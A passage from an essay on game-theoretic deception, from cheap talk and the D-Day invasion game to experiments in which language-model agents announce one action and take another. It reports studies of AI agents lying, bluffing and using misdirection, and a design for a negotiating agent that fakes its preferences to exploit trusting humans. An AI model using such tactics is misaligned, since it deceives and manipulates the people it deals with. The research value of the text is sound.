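2. A level-2 Sender expects the Receiver to believe him. Saying "stag" and hunting it pays 9, while saying "stag" and hunting a hare pays 8, so he also tells the truth.
3. A level-2 Receiver expects to hear "hare" from a level-1 Sender. If he hears "stag" instead, he takes the Sender for an honest level-0 player and hunts the stag.

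Players at higher levels behave like those at level 2. If 40% of players are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2 or 3, 60% of pairs hunt the stag and the average payoff is 8.2. Without messages, all players would hunt hares and get 7 each.

This gives an unusual answer to Aumann. The Receiver trusts "stag" because he thinks the Sender is too simple to lie. He may be wrong about that, but the Sender does play stag. As in Crawford's model, doubts about the other player's rationality give the Receiver a reason to listen. The answer depends on the preference for truth, however small. Ellingsen and Östling acknowledge that messages would have no effect in their model without it.

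Applying the same rules to the invasion game at *a* = 1.5 produces different player types from Crawford's. The level-1 Sender says "Calais" and goes there, because he expects the Receiver to ignore the message. Senders at levels 2 and 3 say "Normandy" and attack Calais. Receivers at levels 1 and 2 believe the message. A level-3 Receiver guards Calais whatever he hears, because he takes "Normandy" for a level-2 lie and "Calais" for a level-1 truth. There are no Inverters at these levels, so nobody tries a double bluff. Crawford's Inverters therefore depend on his assumption that even the simplest lying Sender expects the Receiver to believe him.

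Ellingsen and Östling also give a game in which Senders lie about their plans even though the Receiver could easily work out the truth.

| | Receiver plays Y | Receiver plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender plays W** | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Sender plays X** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

The Sender does better with W whatever the Receiver does, so a Receiver who looks at the Sender's payoffs should play Y. But a level-2 Sender says "X" and plays W. Receivers at levels 1 and 2 believe him and play Z, which gives the Sender 4 instead of 3. Only Receivers at level 3 or higher ignore the message.

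In *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?*, Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström (2018) let one player, the Sender, announce an intention in eight games. Senders used messages both to coordinate and to deceive. The messages affected beliefs and behaviour even in games that players could solve by ruling out inferior choices. Equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model together explained many of the results, but sophisticated Senders were especially hard to reconcile with existing models. This is awkward for Crawford's explanation of D-Day, which relies on a Sophisticated Sender.

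### Lying about a fact or about one's own action

*Lying About What You Know or About What You Do?* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2013) compares the two kinds of lie in a single game, played in a laboratory at Tilburg University. Two players each decide whether to contribute to a common project. Only the Sender knows whether the return is low, intermediate or high. When it is low, neither should contribute, and when it is high, both should. When it is intermediate, a player who contributes loses 10 points and the other player gains 60.

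In one version, the Sender told the Receiver what the return was. In another, the Sender said whether he would contribute. Each version had 64 people, who played 21 rounds with changing partners, and the results come from the last 11 rounds. A selfish Sender facing an intermediate return should lie in both versions, by calling the return high in the first and by announcing a contribution and not making it in the second.

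Senders facing an intermediate return told the truth 21% of the time when they talked about the return and 41% of the time when they talked about their own contribution. They contributed 14% of the time in the first case and 33% in the second. The difference in contributions is statistically significant, but the difference in truthfulness is only marginally significant (*p* = 0.06).

The published percentages for the second version imply this breakdown of what Senders said and did:

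| | Contributed | Did not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Said they would contribute** | 23.5% | 49.3% |
| **Said they would not** | 9.6% | 17.6% |

Two thirds of the messages announcing a contribution were false. Of the true messages, 43% were admissions that the Sender would not contribute.

Serra-Garcia and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in lying. One is that a Sender loses less by being honest about his contribution. He can contribute as he said he would, which costs him only 10 points, whereas admitting that the return is intermediate should cost him 60, because the Receiver would then have no selfish reason to contribute. The other is that "I contribute" sounds like a promise, and people dislike breaking promises.

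To separate the two explanations, they had Senders choose first and then report "I have contributed" or "I have not contributed". Senders could still avoid lying by giving up 10 points, but the message no longer resembled a promise. Contributions at the intermediate return fell to 18%, close to the 14% in the first version. Since 88% of Senders still claimed to have contributed, at least 70% of all Senders lied. This favours the promise explanation, although the fall is again only marginally significant.

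The Receivers' behaviour gives another reason to doubt that the payoff lost through honesty determined how often Senders lied. Receivers contributed 61% of the time after hearing that the return was high and 53% after hearing that it was intermediate, so telling the truth about the return lowered a Sender's payoff by only about 5 points on average. Keeping his word about a contribution lowered it by 10, yet Senders lied more about the return. They may not have known how little they would lose by telling the truth about the return, because so few of them tried it.

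### When Receivers can see past lies

In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) let Receivers judge Senders by their past behavior. They ran 12 sessions of 20 people each, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Everyone played ten rounds of each of three games, with a new partner every round. From the second round on, the Sender announced an action, and the Receiver saw both this announcement and what the Sender had done in the previous round. In half the sessions, the Receiver also saw what the Sender had announced in the previous round, and so could tell whether he had lied.

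The games differ in how credible an announcement should be. In the stag hunt, "I will cooperate" passes both Farrell's and Aumann's tests. The safe choice always pays 55 in this version, so a Sender who has chosen it gains nothing by lying. In *chicken*, each player wants to stand firm while the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. A Sender would carry out either announcement if the Receiver believed it, but he wants the Receiver to think he will stand firm whether or not he means to. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate fails both tests.

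| Game | True announcements when past lies were hidden | True announcements when past lies were visible |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 89% | 90% |
| Chicken | 73% | 81% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 64% |

The two tests predict this ranking. However, the figures for the prisoner's dilemma overstate how reliable promises were, because they include Senders who announced that they would defect and usually did. Of the promises to cooperate, 55% were false when past lies were hidden and 45% when they were visible.

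A past lie strongly predicted another. In the prisoner's dilemma sessions with visible lies, Senders who had promised to cooperate and done so kept their next promise 85% of the time, while those who had promised to cooperate and then defected kept theirs only 7 times out of 93 (8%). Senders who had honestly announced a defection and then promised to cooperate kept that promise 26% of the time, more often than those who had broken a promise.

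Receivers noticed only some of this. They cooperated 17% of the time when a Sender known to have broken a promise made a new one, but 43% of the time with Senders who had kept their last promise, and equally often with those who had openly defected. Once Duffy and Feltovich controlled for the current announcement and the previous action, the previous announcement had no significant effect on what Receivers did. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that the risk of exposure kept Senders honest enough that Receivers did not need to check. That is plausible for the stag hunt but hard to accept for the prisoner's dilemma, where nearly half of the promises were still false.

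The risk of exposure also deters lying only while there is a next round. Among Senders with a record of keeping their promises in the prisoner's dilemma, the share who kept a new promise fell from about 85% to 70% in the last round. Similarly, in Sobel's model, an enemy with a good reputation waits until the end to lie.

### Announcing a move on a circle

A game with more than two possible actions makes it easier to tell an honest Sender from a double-bluffer. In a 2025 experiment reported in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*, Top, de Weerd and colleagues had 21 university students choose among the numbers 1 to 24, arranged on a circle. Both players chose at the same time, and a player scored a point for choosing the number one step clockwise of the other's. Before each round, one player announced a number, and the players alternated in this role.

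If the Sender announces 10, a Receiver who believes him plays 11. A Sender who expects this plays 12, a Receiver who expects that plays 13, and so on. A player's choice therefore indicates how many steps ahead they reasoned, as the size of an exaggeration does when people exaggerate facts. The students' choices clustered at these steps, with Senders most often playing the announced number and less often a number two or four steps past it. Few seemed to reason further ahead.

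The players could also have cooperated, with the Sender always playing the number he announced and the Receiver always playing the next one. They would then have scored in turn and shared a point every round. But Senders played the number they announced in only 26% of rounds against another student and 30% against a computer program that the students could not tell from a person. When two students played each other, one of them always departed from cooperative play within the first three rounds.

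Even so, the announcements were quite informative, since a Sender choosing at random would match his own announcement only 4% of the time. A Receiver who believed every announcement from another student would have scored in 26% of rounds, as long as the Senders did not notice. The two players together actually scored in only 16%. These students seem to have trusted announcements too little, whereas Receivers at Caltech trusted exaggerated reports too much.

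The experiment has several weaknesses. Everyone received 10 euros whatever they scored, so nobody lost money by lying or by being fooled. The screen showed both scores, and 18 of the 21 students described the game in competitive terms, although the instructions told them only to collect points. A bug in the program also affected 59 of its 400 rounds. Top and colleagues add that deceit is hard to tell from ordinary competition here, because after a few rounds both players may assume that the Sender will not do what he announced. If so, his false announcements are closer to babbling than to Fortitude.

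### The missing test of Crawford's game

The experiments with contributions, hunters and circles do not test Crawford's game directly, because they all let both players gain together. The Hong Kong game of heads or tails comes closer, but its averages do not show which rules individual players followed.

A direct test would need two targets of unequal value, opposed interests and a free announcement by the Sender. The experimenter would ask each Receiver in advance which target he would defend after each message. The answers would separate Believers and Inverters from Receivers who defend the better target whatever they hear, which a single round cannot do. The experimenter could then count how many Senders announce the better target and attack the other one, and check whether that number changes with the mix of Receivers as Crawford predicts.

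### Promises between enemies

Crawford's model leaves out promise-keeping. If a Sender dislikes breaking his word, announcing Calais makes an attack on Normandy less attractive to him.

Suppose the Allies choose their target after speaking and lose 0.25 if they do not do what they announced, and the Germans know this. At *a* = 1.5, the Allies do best to say "Normandy". The Germans then guard Normandy half the time, which makes Calais worth 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5 to the Allies, the same as Normandy. Saying "Calais" would earn them only 0.45. The Allies still attack Calais 40% of the time, so the Germans still lose 0.6 on average. The Allies' dislike of breaking their word therefore lowers their own payoff by 0.1 without helping the Germans. The Allies would do better to say nothing if the rules allowed it.

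Promise-keeping has a larger effect if it is a fixed habit of some Senders whom the Receiver cannot identify. A Sender who always keeps his word and prefers Calais behaves as a Truthteller. Between enemies, having more Truthtellers can make it easier for a Sophisticated Sender to deceive, because the Receiver cannot tell the two types apart. In the Fortitude equilibrium at *a* = 1.4, Sophisticated Senders can make up 14% of the population if 10% are Truthtellers, and 28% if 20% are.

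It is less certain whether people feel bound by what they tell an enemy. Most Senders in the Tilburg game broke their word, even though keeping it meant giving up only 10 points to give their partner 60. A Sender who keeps his word to an enemy who believes him gives up the whole victory.

Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that people feel more responsible for a false statement about their own future action because they can still make it true. When their Senders had already acted, this reluctance to lie largely disappeared. The Allies had chosen Normandy before they began to advertise Calais, so their announcement was more like a false report than a broken promise. Promises are more likely to matter between people who know each other, such as Alpha and Gamma. Alpha avoids making one by writing only that he "hopes" to dine on Sunday.

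## Modelling artificial agents that may misstate their plans

A programmer can base most of the design of an agent that receives announcements from a possible enemy on Crawford's Sophisticated players. The agent needs a list of the types of opponent it might meet, the probability of each, and a rule for how each behaves, such as which coast a Believer defends after each message. It then calculates the average payoff of each of its own plans, weighted by those probabilities, and picks the plan with the highest average. The Sophisticated Sender compared its four plans in this way.

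A rule is harder to write when the opponent is also modelling the agent. Crawford solves for an equilibrium between the Sophisticated players. Software designers often stop the reasoning at a fixed depth instead, so the agent models an opponent who models a simpler agent, and so on down to one that models nobody.

### A buyer who hides what he likes

A *partially observable Markov decision process* is a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing everything relevant to its decision. The agent assigns probabilities to what it cannot see, updates them as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In the *interactive* version, the hidden facts include another agent's goals and reasoning.

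*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) applies this framework to a game between a buyer and a seller. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, gaining its value to him minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not how much the buyer values each fruit, and then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange. The buyer then buys one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

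Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values an apple at 0.5 and an orange at 9.5. The calculation below leaves out the random errors in the buyer's choices.

1. A naive buyer, at depth −1, ignores the seller. The orange is worth 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 to him and the apple 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so he walks to the orange.
2. A seller at depth 0 expects a naive buyer. Anyone who walks 9 steps for an orange must value it at 9 or more, so the seller charges 9 for the next one.
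3. A buyer at depth 1 foresees this and takes the apple. The seller concludes only that he values apples at more than 1, and charges 5.25 for an apple and 4.75 for an orange. The buyer then buys the orange he wanted all along.
4. A seller at depth 2 knows that a depth-1 buyer takes the nearby apple whatever his tastes. The choice therefore reveals nothing, and the seller charges 5 for each fruit.
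5. A buyer at depth 3 knows that the seller ignores the apple. But walking to the orange would still reveal his taste for it, so he takes the apple too.

| Buyer's depth | Seller's depth | Buyer walks to | Price of the next orange | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | orange | 9 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | apple | 4.75 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 2 | apple | 5 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2 | apple | 5 | 4.00 |

These agents deceive and become suspicious because they maximise reward using a model of the other agent, not because anyone programmed them to. Scepticism helps the seller very little here. The deception lowered his price by 4.25, and ignoring the false signal recovers only 0.25 of that, because he still doesn't know what the buyer really likes. In the full simulations, which include random errors, Alon and colleagues found that the depth-3 buyer could manage only small extra deceptions, mostly when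 the two fruits were about equally far away.

The invasion game does not settle down like this, because each further step of reasoning turns Believers into Inverters or Inverters into Believers. The two games differ in how an unexpected signal can be interpreted. A buyer who walks 9 steps for an orange probably likes oranges, however deeply he reasons. Announcing "Calais" takes no effort, so an unexpected announcement of it has no such natural interpretation, and Crawford had to assume that the Receiver S1 would respond by guarding Normandy.

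Random errors of the kind Alon and colleagues use would support his assumption. Suppose the Liar W1 usually picks his best plan but sometimes picks another, and picks worse plans less often. He expects the Receiver to believe him, so if he says "Calais", attacking Normandy looks better to him than attacking Calais. S1 should therefore guard Normandy unless W1's choices are close to random. This inference combines the two models and applies only to a Receiver who is certain that he faces W1.

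The buyer-and-seller model shares this weakness, because each agent is certain that its opponent reasons exactly one step less than it does. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that honest partners were tricking them, and did worse as a result. Crawford's Sophisticated players avoid this error by responding to a mixture of types. Deep reasoning also takes a lot of computation, since with three possible models of the opponent at each step, an agent at depth 4 must solve 3⁴ = 81 decision problems.

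### Lying to a negotiator who wants a fair deal

An agent does not need deep recursion if it knows that its audience is trusting. In *The Misrepresentation Game* (AAMAS 2016), Gratch, Nazari and Johnson ask how a selfish agent should lie to a typical human negotiator. They assume that people want a fair split and tell the truth about their preferences if the other side seems to do the same. They also assume that people have a *fixed-pie bias*, meaning they tend to think the other side wants exactly what they want.

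Suppose a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5, while she values apples at $10 each and oranges at nothing. If both are honest, she takes two apples and he takes everything else, and each gets $20. If she claims to like all fruit equally, she can propose taking the three apples and leaving him the three oranges. He thinks each of them gets $15, but she gets $30.

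Her lie is an example of what Gratch and colleagues call the *fixed-pie lie*, claiming the same preferences as one's opponent. They report a proof that it is the best lie when the liar knows those preferences, each side simply ranks the issues, and there is the same amount of each to divide. A liar that does not know them has to ask questions and offer something in return. In their simulations, a liar that answered "me too" to every stated preference did best once it had learned the opponent's full ranking. With fewer questions, honesty sometimes did better, since an early lie can commit the agent to a claimed preference that later works against it.

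Next, 75 people saw a scripted negotiation that always ended in the same offer. Only the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied. When the opponent told the fixed-pie lie, 88% accepted the offer, compared with 58% when it was honest and 56% when it revealed nothing. People rated the liar's offer as fairer but did not rate the liar as more trustworthy.

The participants were imagining the negotiation and could not question the opponent, so the 88% measures how plausible the lie sounds rather than how well it would work in a real exchange. Gratch and colleagues suggest that the man could check her claim simply by proposing the reverse deal, in which he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she would not mind.

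In Crawford's terms, the simulated opponents are all Believers. A Sophisticated Sender facing only Believers would say "Normandy" and take the larger prize at Calais. The fixed-pie lie also wins the larger prize, because none of the simulated opponents defends it.

### Lies fitted to the audience

Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, let the Receiver challenge the Sender's report. The Sender draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. If the Receiver accepts the report, the Sender scores a point for each red marble reported and the Receiver a point for each blue one. If the Receiver challenges a lie, he gains 5 points and the Sender loses 5. If he challenges a true report, the points count as reported, but he loses 5 points.

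The experimenters told players to win by as many points as possible. Accepting a false report of 7 leaves the Receiver 4 points behind, and challenging it puts him 10 ahead, a difference of 14. Challenging a true report loses him 5 points. He should therefore challenge a 7 if he thinks the chance of a lie is above 5/19 (about 26%), and a 10 if he thinks it is above 20%. Bigger lies are worth more to the Sender, but they provoke more challenges.

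In the model, each player responds to a mixture of opponents whose depths of reasoning follow the Poisson distribution used in the cognitive hierarchy model. Oey and colleagues chose a mixture because reasoning between enemies tends to cycle, as it does in the invasion game, and averaging over depths smooths out the cycles. The model predicts that Senders will fit their lies to what the Receiver finds plausible. If people merely disliked big lies, the Receiver's beliefs would not affect how they lied.

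To separate these explanations, the second experiment let the Receiver see the marbles only through a small window, while the Sender saw both the window and the whole box. The 258 participants took turns in both roles, playing against a computer that they thought was a person. The view through the window accounted for about 12% of the variation in the size of lies, and the Sender's view of the whole box for about 0.3%. Senders also lied more often when the window showed mostly red marbles, which made a high report easier to believe.

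This is good evidence that people lie with a particular listener in mind, which requires at least two steps of reasoning, but it does not show how many more steps they take.

In that experiment, the Sender could see everything that the Receiver saw. Real deceivers seldom can, as Rommel's worry about what German aircraft might find over England shows. In Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke's *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production*, 100 people played an oil company reporting bear dens to a surveyor who had inspected only one area. A model in which the company considers what the surveyor may have found there matched people's reports slightly better than a model in which it does not (correlations of 0.90 and 0.87). Removing the model's penalty for lying lowered the correlation more, to 0.80. When the company could not win whatever it said, most people told the truth. In that position, a software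 agent would lie or tell the truth at random unless its designer or its training had given it a reason to prefer the truth.

### When does an agent intend a false belief?

These models calculate which message gives the sender the highest payoff, but they do not determine when sending it counts as deception, which is not always obvious. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program that tosses two coins to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information and whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and hide the fact. The program does not select this announcement for its effect on anyone, even though it looks like a plan to deceive.

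One response is to define belief and intention by how an agent would behave if circumstances were different. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses definitions of this kind. Ward and others had developed them for *causal games*, which are diagrams of how each player's choices affect the others and the payoffs.

- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false.
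- An agent *intends* an outcome if it chose its policy to bring that outcome about. The test is whether it would be content with some alternative policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.
- A Sender *deceives* a Receiver about a statement if the Sender intentionally causes the Receiver's decision, the Receiver believes the statement and it is false, and the Sender does not believe it.

In one example, an army is strong with probability 0.9. A weak army would rather retreat than defend, but it cares more about not being attacked, and the enemy attacks only if the army retreats. A weak army therefore defends, and the enemy stays away, just as it would if it had seen that the army was strong. The weak army would retreat if the enemy were certain to stay away, so it defends in order to prevent the attack, and it deceives the enemy.

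The same definitions can be applied to the Fortitude equilibrium, though Sahbane and colleagues did not do so. The Sender decides to attack Normandy before saying "the attack will come at Calais". A Believer who hears this guards Calais, but would have guarded Normandy had he seen the real plan, so he has a false belief. The honest alternative, saying "Normandy" and attacking there, would fail against the Believer. If he were going to guard Calais anyway, the truth would serve the Sender as well as the lie. The Sender therefore lies to make the Believer guard Calais, which makes this deception.

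The Sophisticated Receiver also counts as believing in an attack on Calais, because he guards it and would have gone to Normandy had he seen the plan. Yet in the worked example he gives that attack a probability of only 50%. A definition based on behaviour cannot distinguish a commander who expects an attack on Calais from one who merely fears it more than an attack on Normandy. This Receiver guards Calais whatever the Sender says, so the Sender does not need the lie to keep him there. If the intention test is applied to each kind of Receiver separately, the Sender therefore does not deceive him. He was not deceived under Sobel's definition either, but that was because the lie made his beliefs more accurate.

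The result depends on which honest policy serves as the alternative. Saying "Calais" and attacking Calais is also honest, but it would earn nothing if the Receiver were certain to guard Calais. If that policy is the alternative, the Sender does not intend the Believer's choice. For announcements about plans, it seems more sensible to use an alternative that keeps the same target and changes only the message.

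Under these definitions, an agent can deceive without lying, as Kongming did with his campfires. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes a game character whose deceptions were 95.8% misdirection, using true statements and framing rather than fabrication. Checking the character's statements for falsehoods would miss most of these deceptions.

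Other researchers define deception without reference to intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the Receiver to a false belief and to an action that benefits the system. This definition is easier to check than one based on intention, but it doesn't distinguish a deliberate lie from an error that happens to benefit the system. It still requires a judgement about the Receiver's beliefs, while definitions based on intention also require a judgement about the system's own beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why a language model's beliefs are hard to judge. Its working test is whether attributing a belief to the system helps to predict its behaviour, but a system that is playing a role may act on beliefs that belong only to the role.

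Considering the Sender's intention is useful in the invasion game. The population contains both Believers and Inverters, so anything the Sender says will give one group a false belief. A rule against ever causing false beliefs would therefore forbid the Sender to speak.

### What follows for training

The conclusions in this part are inferences from the models. An agent trained by trial and error in the invasion game against fully rational opponents gains nothing from sending messages, because by the babbling proof its payoff is *a*/(1 + *a*) whatever it says. Against credulous opponents, the same agent with the same goal gets a higher payoff by lying. Whether lying benefits an agent therefore depends on its opponents as well as its goal.

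The mix of naive opponents matters more than their number. If Sophisticated Receivers always guard Calais, an agent attacking Normandy can change its expected payoff through its choice of message only by the difference between the shares of Believers and Inverters. If 30% of Receivers are Believers and 30% are Inverters, the choice has no effect, even though most Receivers are naive. If the shares differ, training rewards the message that fools the more common type, whether that message is true or false.

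An agent's honesty in one setting is weak evidence about its behaviour in another. An agent that sends random messages to sceptical opponents may have had nothing to gain from lying, and one that tells the truth to Inverters may be deceiving them. A tester would learn more by keeping the agent's goal fixed and changing the audience. Shkolnikov did something similar with two language models playing a trader, and both leaned more towards concealment when the manager did not already know the truth.

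### Where the translation breaks down

Crawford's simplest players take messages literally, which requires words with an accepted meaning. Agents that learn to signal from scratch may have no such meanings. If one of them always sends signal A before attacking Calais and signal B before attacking Normandy, its behaviour does not show whether it is honest or consistently lying in a language where the two signals' meanings are swapped. An observer can still check whether its signals mislead anyone, but cannot tell whether they are lies. Agents trained on human language avoid this problem to the extent that they use words as people do.

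To lie about a plan, an agent must also have a plan. Shkolnikov told the two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to that point, every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own choice. When asked later, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the text stated a secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. A language model can therefore keep to a plan written in its context, but a later report of a plan does not show that one existed earlier. If an agent says "Calais" before anything has settled its target and then goes to Normandy, it is inconsistent but has not lied in the sense used for Crawford's Senders.

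Repeated meetings also change which plan is best, because an agent can work out its partner's type from past behaviour. Suppose the original Receivers, with 45% Believers, 15% Inverters and 40% Sophisticated, never change their behaviour, and *a* = 1.4. In the first meeting, the Fortitude plan of saying "Calais" and attacking Normandy earns 0.85, while acting like a Liar, by saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais, earns 0.63. But only Believers guard Normandy after hearing "Normandy", so a Sender who acts like a Liar can identify them and then earn 1.4 against each Believer and 1 against everyone else, an average of 0.63 + 0.55 = 1.18 per later meeting. After the Fortitude plan, the Sender can identify only the Inverters, and earns an average of 1.06 per later meeting. Over two meetings, the Fortitude plan still earns more, 1.91 against 1.81. Over three, acting like a Liar earns slightly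 more, 2.99 against 2.97.

Real opponents would also learn, which strengthens the case for starting as a Liar. All Mortal Senders attack Calais, so a Sender who lands in Normandy reveals that he is Sophisticated, and a Receiver who remembers this will no longer treat him as a possible Truthteller. Other agents may also pass on what they have seen. In the simulation in *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs*, agents gossip about one another's honesty, and a lying agent tries to protect its reputation by basing each message on its estimate of what the listener already believes.

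Finally, one program may be able to read another's code. If the Receiver can read a Sender's fixed plan, he always guards the right coast and the lie is useless. The Sender can best protect against this by randomising at the last moment with the equilibrium probabilities, because the Receiver can then learn the odds from the code but not the outcome. At *a* = 1.4 this guarantees the Sender an expected payoff of 0.583. If a Receiver reads the code with probability *x*, and otherwise behaves as before, the Fortitude plan earns 0.85(1 − *x*) on average, so it is better than randomising only while *x* is below about 31%.

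Between partners, readable code would make announcements more credible. In a stag hunt, a hunter whose program visibly carries out whatever it announces can say "stag" and be believed, because the announcement is no longer cheap talk. This works only if the code the partner reads is the code that runs, and if the partner can understand it. The second condition is hard to meet for a large neural network, because inspecting its numerical weights may not reveal what it will do.

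## Do trained agents announce one action and take another?

Language models can play the Sender because they can announce a plan in ordinary words and then act. Agents built on these models often announce one action and take another, even when nobody has told them to lie. This mismatch is a lie in Crawford's sense only if the agent already had a different plan when it spoke, and most studies don't record what the agent planned.

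### Naming one target and striking another

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that resembles the invasion game. They simulated worlds of 20 agents, each controlled by the language model gpt-5-mini and linked to about five neighbours. The agents build up industry and armed forces, use up a shared stock of natural resources, and may attack one neighbour per turn. An attacker with the larger force wins and takes some of the victim's industry. In most versions, each agent also tells its neighbours whom, if anyone, it will attack next turn.

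Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents did next. The share of false declarations was 44% when the instructions did not give permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most of the false ones were bluffs, in which an agent threatened a neighbour and attacked nobody, or diversions, in which it named one neighbour and attacked another. Diversions, which most resemble Fortitude, rose from 17% of all declarations to 34% with permission. At most 2% of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack, but that share would be low even for treacherous agents if they seldom promised peace.

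A turn passes between the declaration and the attack, and the situation can change in that time. An agent with five neighbours that chose its target again at random would attack one it hadn't named four times out of five, without meaning to mislead anyone. The effect of permission to lie is better evidence of deliberate lying, because permission gives an agent no obvious reason to change its plans more often. But an instruction that mentions lying may also suggest to a language model that the game is about lying.

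When agents could make declarations, the share of runs in which the natural resources ran out and everyone lost fell from 40% to 7%, but the average share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. These changes do not show that the neighbours believed the declarations, because each agent also saw its own last declaration before it moved, which may have influenced its choice.

Messages can make language models play more steadily. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models play repeated two-player games. The models changed their action from one round to the next 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them. This rate doesn't measure whether the models' actions matched their messages, so it isn't evidence of whether they lied.

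### Lies and changed plans

To tell a lie from a changed plan, an experimenter has to know what the agent planned when it made its announcement. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play together for ten rounds. In each round, every agent privately wrote down what it intended to do, then took its turn to announce an action to the others, and finally chose an action. It could see its own plan both when it announced and when it chose.

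The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when all five used the same model. The figure in brackets is the share of these cases in which the announcement already differed from the written plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diners order a cheap or an expensive meal and split the bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| A bar is fun only if fewer than half the players go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
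| Fishermen share a lake that collapses if they take too much | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Everyone loses unless someone volunteers | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Players contribute to a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| The lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In the games where agents broke almost every announcement, they nearly always planned to. Results are mixed in other games, where simply comparing announcements with moves can count changes of plan as lies and miss lies that came true. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 broke 29% of its announcements, but almost all of these were changes of plan. In another 18% of cases, it lied about its plan and then did what it had announced.

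Shi and colleagues warn that a model's written plan may not reflect the process that led to its choice. This matters less where the plan reliably predicts the move, as in the dinner game. The plan was also in the agents' context, and Shkolnikov found that language models keep to plans written there. A more practical worry is that the instructions may have suggested that the intended action and the announcement could differ, because they asked for the two separately.

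Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a companion experiment in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. They told nine language models what the models had supposedly announced in one-shot versions of the same games, then asked what they would actually do. The models departed from the announcement 56.6% of the time. The experimenters had made up the announcements, so the models had no plan to misstate, and none of these departures is a lie in Crawford's sense.

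It is also unclear whether 56.6% is a high rate. The experimenters went through every possible announcement in turn, so a model that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two options and five times out of six in the three games with six options. That averages 66.7% if each game counts equally, which is exactly the published rate for GPT-5-mini at every group size. The average model broke its announcements less often than this, so they seem to have influenced its choices somewhat.

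A second language model read the explanations for 20,428 of these departures and found little or no sign in most of them that the first model recognised it was breaking its word. Shi and colleagues infer that the main problem is models pursuing payoffs without reflection. This is plausible, but the instructions asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

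### Do agents lie when it pays?

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025), the model chose its action before writing a message to the other player, who chose last. A message that misstated the model's choice was therefore false when sent and couldn't be explained by a later change of plan. In the main game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so their interests are completely opposed. Taylor and Bergen compared this game with a stag hunt, a game in which every payoff is zero, and a version in which the other player had already chosen, so no message could affect the result.

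All 18 models misstated their choice in at least some conditions, and they generally did so more when deception could benefit them. This is good evidence that incentives influence lying. Against a fully rational Receiver, truth and lies do equally well in this game, so a Sender who lies more often when interests are opposed seems to expect, as Crawford's W1 does, that the Receiver will believe the lie.

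The results in *When Agents Lie* partly agree. GPT-5.2 and Claude lied least in the game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward, which gives the players the most reason to work together. Claude announced its effort truthfully every time in that game. But Llama often lied to no purpose, in ways that look more like habit than an attempt to exploit anyone. In the dinner game, Llama agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, although a player always gets a higher payoff by ordering the expensive meal. In the bar game, their average payoff was almost exactly zero, so nearly all of them must have announced that they would go and then stayed at home, when any one of them could have gained 10 by going.

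Repetition reduced lying in some games. In the shared-pool game, GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke nearly every announcement in the first round, but only 5% and 8%, respectively, in the last. The payoffs imply that by then GPT-5.2 agents were openly keeping practically all their tokens, while Claude agents were contributing about two of their five tokens each.

The GPT-5.2 agents in the dinner game kept promising cheap meals and ordering expensive ones for all ten rounds, though each earned exactly what it would have earned by being selfish and honest about it. Ellingsen and Östling assume that players tell the truth unless they gain by lying. That assumption would explain why selfish agents stop lying once nobody trusts them, but not why these agents kept lying.

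### Do credulous partners attract lies?

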